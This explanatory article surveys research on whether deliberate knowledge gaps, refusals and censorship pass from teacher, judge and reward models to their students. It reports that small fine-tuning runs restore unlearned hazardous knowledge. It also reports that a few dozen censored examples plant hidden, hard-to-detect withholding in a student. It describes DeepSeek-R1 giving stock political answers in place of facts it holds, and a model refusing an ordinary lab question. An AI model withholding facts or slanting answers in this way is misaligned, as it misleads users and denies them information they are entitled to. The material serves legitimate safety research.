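# How knowledge gaps and slants pass from AI teachers, judges and reward models to the models they train

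## What is a deliberate knowledge gap, and how could it pass from one model to another?

A language model has a knowledge gap when it cannot or will not give information on a subject that comparable models give. Some gaps are accidents of the training text, but a gap is deliberate when a developer creates it on purpose, for example by making a model ignorant of the parts of biology that bear on weapons. Developers also use models to write training text for newer models and to grade their answers. Suppose a developer trains a model without text on those parts of biology, then has it write biology lessons for a second model and grade a third model's answers to biology questions. The second and third models might also end up ignorant of those parts of biology, even though nobody chose that. How likely this is depends on how the developer made the original gap and on what passes between the models.

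### How models train other models

A model gets nearly all of its factual knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and it turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Either stage can use synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate either the written outputs of another model, the teacher, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

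Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples to copy. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores usually go back to preference comparisons. Here is an invented one. A user asks what to do about a wasp sting. Answer A recommends washing the sting and holding ice to it. Answer B gives the same advice and adds that swelling in the throat calls for an ambulance. An annotator picks B. From many thousands of such picks the developer trains a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number r, normally on the assumption that

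P(annotator prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

B wins half the time when the scores are equal and about 88% of the time when it leads by two points. Developers also tend to add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, called the reference model, so that it doesn't start producing gibberish that happens to score well.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the annotator that supplies the preferences or scores is a model instead of a person. One version is Constitutional AI. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes it as a method in which written principles guide critiques and revisions of answers, and the resulting preferences drive the reinforcement learning. A language model that scores, ranks or labels another model's answers is called a judge.

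### Taking the text out

The most thorough way to make a gap is to filter the pretraining data, which is common practice. OpenAI, for example, describes using safety classifiers on GPT-5's training data to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Companies rarely publish how much they removed or what difference it made, so the best public evidence comes from researchers who trained models to study filtering.

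In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. The first stage was a keyword search that passed every document containing fewer than two terms from a blocklist. This let through about 92% of the documents with almost no computation. In the second stage, a small classifier assessed the meaning of the remaining documents and kept those that contained blocklisted terms but not the targeted knowledge. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword search had flagged.

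They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical except for the filtering. Each took a multiple-choice exam on the target biology, and a harder version that scores each candidate answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | Target biology, options visible | Target biology, options scored separately | Broad exam (MMLU) |
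|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword search, plus classifier in the final training phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options visible, they kept half or more of their margin over chance. Some of that remainder is probably test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original exam, before O'Brien and colleagues removed guessable questions. Filtering did little damage to performance elsewhere. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that produced a much milder gap. Filtering cut a score on weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the margin over the 25% expected from guessing. A model described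 as "filtered" can therefore retain a good deal of knowledge about the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the target subject. Scores rose but, according to the group's plain-language summary, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. That is more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards they compared it with, all of which developers add after pretraining. In absolute terms it is not a lot. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, price one such fine-tuning run at about $50, provided that somebody already has the right documents. (The documents may be the expensive part. The biology papers came from a project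 whose datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make.)

A different test may matter more for inheritance. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on general encyclopedia text, and the gap did not change. Most training after pretraining is unrelated to the missing subject, and this result suggests that it would leave the gap in place.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. A filtered model with a search tool or a textbook chapter in its prompt might therefore write good lessons on the subject filtered from its training data, and whether its gap reaches a student could depend on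 how the developer set up the prompt.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a page about water-saving farms may contain one sentence on food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. They either let the model see the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained on filtered documents matched an unfiltered model trained with roughly one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and Roland, Cubuktepe and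 colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend for document filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford also looked at what filtered models write when asked about medicine. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and another offered cancer and heart disease as explanations for dry lips. So a teacher with this kind of gap is liable to write a fluent but wrong lesson if prompted to cover the missing subject.

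### Unlearning and refusal

Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a model that has already been trained. The simplest technique, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the target text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal response to the target text towards a random vector while holding its response to other text steady. The removed subject often comes back. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that after an unlearned model was fine-tuned on just 400 general instruction-following examples, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded more often, about 40% of the time. It concludes that the abilities had been suppressed rather than fully erased.

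A deliberate knowledge gap seems harder to reverse when unlearning happens during pretraining than when it happens afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, fine-tuning this model to match the medical performance of an unfiltered one took some 20 times as much text as fine-tuning a model trained with filtering alone. When they instead applied representation misdirection to the filtered model after pretraining, it took only about 1.5 times as much.

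The third method leaves the knowledge alone and trains the model to refuse or deflect questions about the subject. Users often meet this kind of gap. In the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a laboratory method for clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor answered, as did every open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in the comparison. The refusal may have come from a safety filter around the model rather than from the model's own training. Either way, a developer who collects the product's answers as training data would collect the refusal too. Ball and Hackemann point out that the technique that keeps bomb-making instructions out of an answer can also keep out historical facts or political opinions.

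### Lacking a fact and withholding it

A model lacks a fact it never learned or no longer holds, and withholds a fact it holds but does not state. Refusal training makes a model withhold facts, while filtering its training data comes close to making it lack them. Unlearning is meant to remove facts, but often it only makes the model withhold them.

Conversation alone may not reveal whether a model lacks knowledge or merely fails to use it, so researchers fine-tune the model. Roland and colleagues train each model on the same small sample of text about the missing subject, about half a million tokens, and measure how much its performance recovers. A large recovery suggests that the model already had the knowledge, though a model that learns quickly could also pick something up from the sample. The encyclopedia test in *Deep Ignorance* avoids this ambiguity by fine-tuning on text that is not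 about biology. Alongside the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues tested models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of the target subject. Those models rapidly regained their biology scores. They could hardly have learned the facts from unrelated text, so the knowledge must still have been in the models.

A model can lack knowledge of a subject and still recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text could tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered models could, apparently because the words looked unfamiliar. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the placeholder variant refused held-out medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology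 from infectious disease. A judge with this kind of gap might well recognise that an answer is about the forbidden subject but be unable to tell whether it is right.

### What passes between the models

The most obvious channel is the text that the source model writes. If the lessons in the opening example skip or garble the missing biology, they cannot teach it. A student that learned the subject in pretraining loses nothing directly by studying these lessons afterwards, but a student that depends on them has nowhere else to learn it. Distillation from token probabilities may be more likely to pass on the gap, because the student also copies the teacher's bad guesses about the missing facts. Rathi and Radford cite work that does this on purpose, distilling from an unlearned teacher so that the student never acquires the unwanted knowledge. A teacher that has the knowledge but withholds it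 can instead pass on its refusals, because they are text that the student can learn to imitate.

A knowledge gap can pass from one model to another without anyone intending it, because people publish what models write and later models train on it. Ball and Hackemann note that whoever filters or manipulates public data can influence other models without those models' developers knowing.

A knowledge gap can also pass through scores. In the wasp sting example, suppose the judge lacks the fact about throat swelling. If it gives A and B the same score, reinforcement learning does not favour the warning, and the policy keeps the reference model's tendency to include or omit it. If the judge also slightly favours short answers, A wins, and over many rounds the warning drops out of the policy's answers. The policy may still hold the fact, but it has learned not to state it.

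Models also grade training data. O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to choose the terms for their blocklist and to label about 75,000 web documents for training the classifier. A smaller Llama model rewrote scientific papers as lectures, articles and exams to give the classifier more varied examples. The blind spots of these Llama models could have affected which documents the filter removed from the training data.

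The last channel is the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single score, then fine-tuning it on preference comparisons. If the starting model lacks knowledge of a subject, the comparisons are unlikely to supply it, because they show which answer somebody preferred and seldom explain the facts behind the choice. If the starting model has the knowledge but withholds it, the facts are still in the weights, and the reward model may be able to use them when it scores an answer. Both expectations are extrapolated from the fine-tuning tests described above, which measured how well models answer questions or predict text, not how well they score other models' answers.

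### Why an omission is not a kind of slant

A slant is a systematic preference for some content, value or wording over another of equal merit. The difference between a gap and a slant resembles Ball and Hackemann's distinction between censorship, which suppresses information, and manipulation, which distorts what the user perceives. A gap is much harder to audit than a slant because it leaves no text to read or count. A hundred thousand biology lessons that never mention one branch of virology would look ordinary. An auditor would notice the gap only by comparing them with a list of expected topics or with a comparable model's output.

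Most experiments on what models pass to one another concern slants. The best known are about subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to the trait. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, covers cases in which the trait was a fondness for owls or a readiness to recommend violence. Such results might also be evidence about knowledge gaps, but each inference from one to the other needs its own argument, because there are reasons to expect omissions to behave differently.

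A slant can influence the student with every example, even when the student has read plenty of text that leans the other way. An omission only leaves something untaught, and any other source can make up for it. Small amounts may be enough. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents, and when they corrupted a small share of their own filter's labels, the filter became markedly less effective. By this reasoning, a gap should pass to the student only if nearly all of the student's sources share it, whereas a single slanted source might be enough to pass on a slant.

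The other reason comes from experiments with filtering pretraining data. Removing documents worked for biology, but when other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so a model that never sees those documents doesn't learn the facts, while a propensity such as rudeness needs no exact knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. If they are right, a student model could pick up its teacher's manner from training examples on any subject, but its knowledge of virology would depend on whether its training covered virology.

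## Does a student lack the knowledge its teacher was made to lack?

A student can end up without the knowledge its teacher was made to lack, but this depends heavily on what the student knew before distillation. If it starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's predictions, it ends up about as ignorant as the teacher, but a student that already knew the subject can learn to imitate the same teacher almost perfectly and still keep the knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed both outcomes in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in experiments meant to make unlearning harder to undo.

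### Two students of one teacher

Lee and colleagues chose two bodies of knowledge that are easy to separate from everything else. They tried to remove Korean from models while keeping English and, in a separate setting, to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Each setting started with two models of the same architecture. The reference model was trained on everything, and the oracle was trained without the unwanted subject. The oracle is the ideal result of unlearning because it never learned that subject. In the language setting, both models had 100 million parameters. The reference model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on only the English. In the arithmetic setting, both had 300 million parameters, and extra English text replaced the multiplication and division problems in the oracle's training data.

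They then trained two students to imitate the oracle. One started from random weights and the other from a copy of the reference model, which already knew Korean or could already multiply. Both students read the same documents. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities for the next token towards the oracle's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

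Here p(t) is the oracle's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly, and for both students it fell close to zero. Half the documents in the language setting were Korean, so the copy of the reference model learned to reproduce the oracle's poor predictions on Korean text too.

The students were now almost indistinguishable by their outputs, so Lee and colleagues told them apart with a relearning test, which fine-tunes a model on the removed subject and measures how fast its performance recovers. The test ran for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean. Because the speed of recovery depends on the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), they repeated the test at ten learning rates and took the fastest recovery at each point.

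The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle, but the one that started from the reference model relearned much faster in both settings and at every learning rate.

A likely explanation is that training changes a model only as much as needed to make its outputs match the oracle's. A network that can read Korean can reproduce the predictions of a model that can't if training stops the ability from affecting its output, even though the ability remains. A random network has no such ability, and nothing in the oracle's predictions would lead it to develop one. This would explain why the student with random weights lacked Korean, while the copy of the reference model still had it but didn't show it in its outputs.

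An ordinary exam would have missed this difference. Rathi and Radford likewise found that the size of a gap before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how long it would last. They compared their medical filtering with representation misdirection, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model was at first much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned one. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much, so the advantage of filtering isn't always large.

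### When the teacher only withholds

Few developers have an oracle to distil from, since making one means sorting the whole pretraining corpus and training again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried teachers that were easier to make, applying one of three unlearning methods to the reference model.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on the rest. It minimises

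L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term on the right is the usual loss for predicting the next token, on the unwanted and the wanted text respectively. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) replaces the first term with one that pushes the model towards treating every token as equally likely whenever it reads unwanted text. The third method was representation misdirection, or RMU.

These methods don't all produce the same kind of ignorance. The reference model's loss on Korean was about 3.5. MaxEnt raised it to about 12.4, close to what a model would get by assigning equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. GradDiff raised it above 30, which requires confident wrong predictions.

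All three kinds of teacher relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues then distilled each one into a student of the same size with random weights, and these students relearned far more slowly than their teachers. Some were nearly as slow as the oracle. A student can therefore end up with less of the knowledge than its teacher still has, because it learns only from the teacher's outputs, which in this case barely expressed that knowledge.

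The benefit was smallest for RMU in the arithmetic setting, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the teacher's quality. The reference model answered about 87% of problems correctly in both the wanted operations (addition and subtraction) and the unwanted ones (multiplication and division). After MaxEnt, the teacher scored 80% on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%. Besides damaging the wanted skills more, RMU left more of the unwanted ones intact, so the teacher's outputs may have given the student a little multiplication to learn from. The student still relearned more slowly than the RMU teacher did.

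### Starting weights by degrees

A fresh network and an intact copy are two ends of a range. Lee and colleagues explored the middle with a method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It unlearns a model, damages a copy of the result, and repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged version. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where θ_suppressed stands for the weights of the unlearned model and N for random noise of the kind that normally initialises a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy. With both at 1 it is a new network.

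They held β at 0.1, varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, and continued the repair until the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or had gone through the pretraining data once. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. In the language setting this tradeoff was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of 0.55 or more. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. This approach took 60 to 80% of the computation of retraining, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Changing β mattered much less than changing α.

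UNDO is good evidence about inheritance because it varies the student's starting weights by degrees while keeping the teacher the same. Students that retained less of the knowledgeable model lacked knowledge of the subject more thoroughly after training.

The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and tested the result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge relevant to weapons. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher had gone through MaxEnt or RMU. But it also lowered performance on the broad MMLU exam by nearly 5%, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning against MMLU performance about as well.

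The researchers suspect that they didn't train for long enough. The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion on which Google trained the model. In the small experiments, an α of 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. With α at 0.6, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, the level of random guessing. They used an α of 0.25 instead, so the WMDP result comes from a student that kept most of its old weights. It doesn't show what would happen to a large model that started from scratch.

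The WMDP experiments also showed that the result of a relearning test can depend on the fine-tuning recipe. Lee and colleagues tried several recipes with different data, text lengths and learning rates. Some recipes slightly damaged the weights before fine-tuning. One rival method held up well against most recipes but did much worse when the weights were damaged first. Slow recovery under a single recipe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

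### How far the rule reaches

These experiments support the rule that a student's starting weights largely determine whether it ends up without the knowledge its teacher lacks. This matters most to developers who distil small models from scratch to save running costs.

It is uncertain how well the rule applies to large models and real subjects. Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, and English text gives little help in learning it. A hazardous branch of virology, by contrast, is a tiny part of the pretraining corpus and closely related to other subjects in it. A student might infer some of it from ordinary biology, even if its teacher never mentions it.

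Another limit is that the students in Lee and colleagues' experiments learned from full token probabilities. A developer who collects answers from another company's model usually gets only the text. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) suggests why this difference could matter. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers as teachers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to zero after 112. The teachers saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They stopped training two of the teachers early, when these had memorised the sums they saw but not yet learned the general rule.

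Students trained on these teachers' probabilities, softened so that unlikely answers kept some weight, failed on new sums just as their teachers did, even when they trained five times as long as the teachers. But when Behrens and Zdeborová sharpened the probabilities until nearly all the weight was on the teacher's top answer, students with enough examples learned the rule and outperformed the teacher. Text resembles the sharpened version, since it records which token the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were. A student that learns from text may therefore be less limited by its teacher's ignorance, at least where correct examples let it infer what the teacher never learned. It can't infer an isolated fact, such as the name of an enzyme, in this way.

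The students were trained on documents from the forgotten domain, but the Korean text didn't teach them Korean because their targets were the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next words. With the actual words as targets, the same text would have taught them the language. Rathi and Radford found that seeing text without training to predict it can still make a domain easier to relearn. Their model that saw medical tokens this way needed less than a quarter as much text to relearn medicine as the model that saw only placeholders. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, any such effect must have been small, since the student with random weights relearned about as slowly as an oracle that had seen no Korean.

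Developers who train a student on text sampled from its teacher would rarely reproduce this setup, because a teacher that doesn't know Korean writes almost none. A student that already knew Korean would then see no examples that taught it to suppress that knowledge, and might keep using Korean much as before. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues did not test sampled text.

### Can an unfiltered teacher put the knowledge back?

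The opposite worry is that a developer filters a subject out of the pretraining data, then reintroduces it by training the model on text from an unfiltered teacher. *Deep Ignorance* showed that scientific papers on the missing subject can restore part of the model's knowledge of it, and a capable teacher could presumably write something just as instructive. It might even do so without being asked. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can recite its own training data, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to that data.

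Researchers first studied this kind of leak as a privacy problem. In 2023, *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, by Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, showed that distillation gives only limited protection to the people in a teacher's training data. Some had hoped it would protect them because the student never sees the data itself. In one case, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only predictions about ten other images, most of which weren't birds. A trace of the training data therefore gets through distillation, but detecting that a teacher saw a photograph is much less than learning what was in it.

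Behrens and Zdeborová came closer to showing that facts themselves can pass. They had the language model GPT-2 memorise 6,000 strings of random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes, so the class of an unseen string couldn't be worked out by reasoning. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the strings and tested the students on the rest. A student trained on 20% of the strings classified 21% of the others correctly, and one trained on 80% got 65% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The teacher's probabilities for some facts evidently contained information about others. The student shared the teacher's architecture and had the same kind of pretraining, which may have helped, since shared starting weights also matter in subliminal learning. The effect depended on softened probabilities, so it gives little reason to expect that ordinary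 text leaks facts it doesn't mention.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a more ordinary fine-tuning setting, students trained on the teacher's probabilities inherited only 2% of its memorisation, although they gained 78% of its advantage in generalisation over standard fine-tuning. Students trained on the teacher's written outputs inherited 2.7 times as many of the difficult examples. Memorised passages may therefore pass more readily through text than through probabilities, but the paper measured verbatim recall, not whether students had learned the facts.

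Nobody seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would take a model whose training data had a subject filtered out, train it on an unfiltered teacher's text about something else, and measure how much it learned about the missing subject. The closest substitute comes from historical language models. Researchers first train these models only on text from before a certain date, deliberately leaving out everything after it, and then often use modern models to help with the later stages of training.

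*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models by asking them about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond what the question gave away. The table shows the share of events each model could describe.

| Model and cutoff | Training after pretraining | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
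|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 1930 | None | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, 1930 | Historical reference books, then ratings by and chats with Claude models | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | None | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, 1913 | 287,860 answers in the wording of pre-1913 documents | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, 1900 | Answers written freely by modern models | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The extra training probably made talkie better at stating what it had already learned. Its recall of later events tripled, but only from about three events to about nine, out of 1,025, and its recall of earlier events rose sixfold at the same time. TypewriterLM's recall of later events also rose, even though its tuning answers contained only words from old documents and a short list of function words. Luo and colleagues traced two of its anachronisms, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of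 1964, to pretraining volumes with misleading dates. Some journals had entered the corpus under the year of their first issue.

GPT-1900 comes closest to being a filtered model tuned on an unfiltered teacher's text, and it shows almost no leaked knowledge. But it also knows little about its own period, and without results from before its tuning, it is hard to say what the teacher's modern answers added. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, no model in the comparison scored above 0.1% on later events.

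Tuning data may restore little of the missing knowledge because it contains so little of it. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using a small OpenAI model to remove examples that mentioned real people, events or dates. Most examples passed because they consisted largely of formatting instructions, mathematics and code. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) applied a similar screen to more than 420,000 examples, some written by GPT-3, and tuned models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. When asked to complete a list of US presidents, these models were right in 67 of 83 cases within their cutoffs and never right about a later election. This is reassuring about screened data, but no model was trained on the unscreened data for comparison.

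Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DatedGPT* that later knowledge in a modern model's answers can be hard to detect and filter. So they had a modern model write question-and-answer pairs for tuning using only words from a source document of the right year and a fixed set of connecting words. A script rejected any pair that broke this rule. The rule prevents a teacher from adding names or terms that the document lacks, but the teacher's choice of questions could still reveal what it knows.

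Modern models can also reintroduce missing knowledge before pretraining starts, when they are used to transcribe the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, needed machine-readable copies of old books and newspapers. A model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern vision-language models, which read images and write text, transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they also tend to insert modern facts into the old documents. They haven't reported how much of this a model would learn, and they are building their own transcription system for historical text.

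## Does a student withhold what its teacher withholds?

A student learns to withhold information about a subject if its training data contains examples of the teacher doing so, and a few dozen examples can be enough. If the data contains none of the teacher's refusals, the student mostly keeps answering questions about the subject, at least when it learns from written text.

Much of the evidence comes from Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, as Chinese rules require. As the think tank CEIAS explains in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a company seeking approval for a public model must submit a test set of 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse or stay within state-approved limits on at least 90% of them. At least some of these models have the facts but withhold them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou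 and Ferrara, 2025) compared the answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with the reasoning it writes before answering. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but R1 left them out of the answer or reworded them.

### What R1's students inherited

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and Llama models (from Meta) on about 800,000 examples from R1. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these students had picked up R1's censorship.

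Naseh and colleagues needed prompts that R1 censors and other models don't. A public collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many were requests that any cautious model would decline. So the researchers made their own set. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects using an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions about them. They also searched two collections of Reddit and Twitter posts, each containing about 85 million posts, for questions that people had asked. They discarded any prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, then kept only the prompts that R1 censored. This left 10,030 prompts in English, about nine-tenths of them from social media.

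When R1 censored an answer, it skipped its usual reasoning. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come. In the other 2.7% it openly refused. Both responses leave a knowledge gap, but the stock answers also add a slant, because they give one political position in place of the information.

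The six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts, or roughly 15 to 30 answers each. In most of these answers, the student wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before it refused or gave a stock answer. Most of the questions they censored were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. R1 had censored all 10,030 prompts, because the researchers chose only prompts that it censored, so the transmission ratio was at most 0.003. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them.

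Naseh and colleagues found almost no transfer of R1's censorship to the distilled models that DeepSeek released. They produced strong transfer only in a separate experiment, in which they added censored answers to the training data themselves. Later papers don't always report this accurately. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), for example, cites the study as evidence that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it".

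However, they may have found too little withholding. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the same six students on 1,455 other prompts about subjects sensitive in China and got very different figures.

| Student of R1 | Censored, Naseh and colleagues' prompts | Openly refused, Cyberey and Evans' prompts | Skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
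| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.26% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.29% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.30% | 44% | 75% |

Some of this difference must come from the choice of prompts. Cyberey and Evans seem to have drawn most of theirs from the collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected, so some refusals could reflect ordinary caution. They took the rest from a set of prompts selected because an earlier Qwen model refused them, so a student that started as a Qwen model may have inherited some refusals from that model rather than from its teacher.

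The three students skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of sensitive prompts, including nearly all the ones they refused. They skipped it no more than about 5% of the time on plainly harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime, so ordinary caution doesn't explain the skipping. R1 shows the same pattern, and the students probably learned it from R1.

It is harder to say why Naseh and colleagues saw so little censorship in the students, and neither study settles the question. Many of their prompts were rambling social media posts, which might trigger a student's censorship less reliably than direct questions. But about 1,000 were direct questions written by GPT-4o, and even if all of a student's censored answers had been to those, it would have censored only about 3% of them. The two groups may also have used different wording and layout around their prompts, which can affect whether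 these models reason before answering.

A student that started from an American model gives clearer evidence that some censorship passed from teacher to student. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The distilled version refused topics in every China-related category they listed, including human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. The original Llama refused none of these, so the distilled version's refusals can't have come from Meta. The distilled version presumably retains much of Llama's knowledge of these subjects but withholds it. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model refuses, so their results show that the refusals exist but not how common they are. In Naseh and colleagues' test, the 70B Llama student had the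 lowest censorship rate of the six students.

Taken together, the three studies suggest that R1's students inherited some of its censorship, but much less reliably than R1 showed it.

### What a few added examples can do

To test how easily a student could acquire R1's full censorship behavior, Naseh and colleagues added between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to an existing set of 1,000 distillation examples for teaching reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five passes through the data, then tested it on 200 other Taiwan prompts that R1 had censored. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was censored.

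With 30 added examples, under 3% of the training set, the student censored 191 of the 200 answers, or 95.5%. Its reasoning scores hardly changed:

| Training data | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No censored answers | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 30 censored answers | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference there is one problem. The drop on MATH 500 is larger in absolute terms, but the scores didn't fall steadily as the researchers added examples. A developer who checked the student only on benchmarks like these probably wouldn't notice that it had stopped answering questions about Taiwan.

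The more Taiwan examples the training data contained, the more the student censored prompts about other Chinese subjects. It also became more likely to answer ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. These answers weren't necessarily wrong, but the student had apparently learned to skip its reasoning as well as to avoid certain subjects, and it skipped its reasoning on a wider range of questions. A deliberate gap could therefore be wider in the student than in its training examples.

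Naseh and colleagues next kept the number of added examples at ten but changed their content. Ten randomly chosen examples, nearly all of them stock answers, gave a censorship rate of 82%. Choosing ten clearly worded questions on different aspects of Taiwan raised the rate only to 84.5%. Replacing every answer with the same refusal sentence raised it to 98.5%. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise than stock answers, which have to fit the question.

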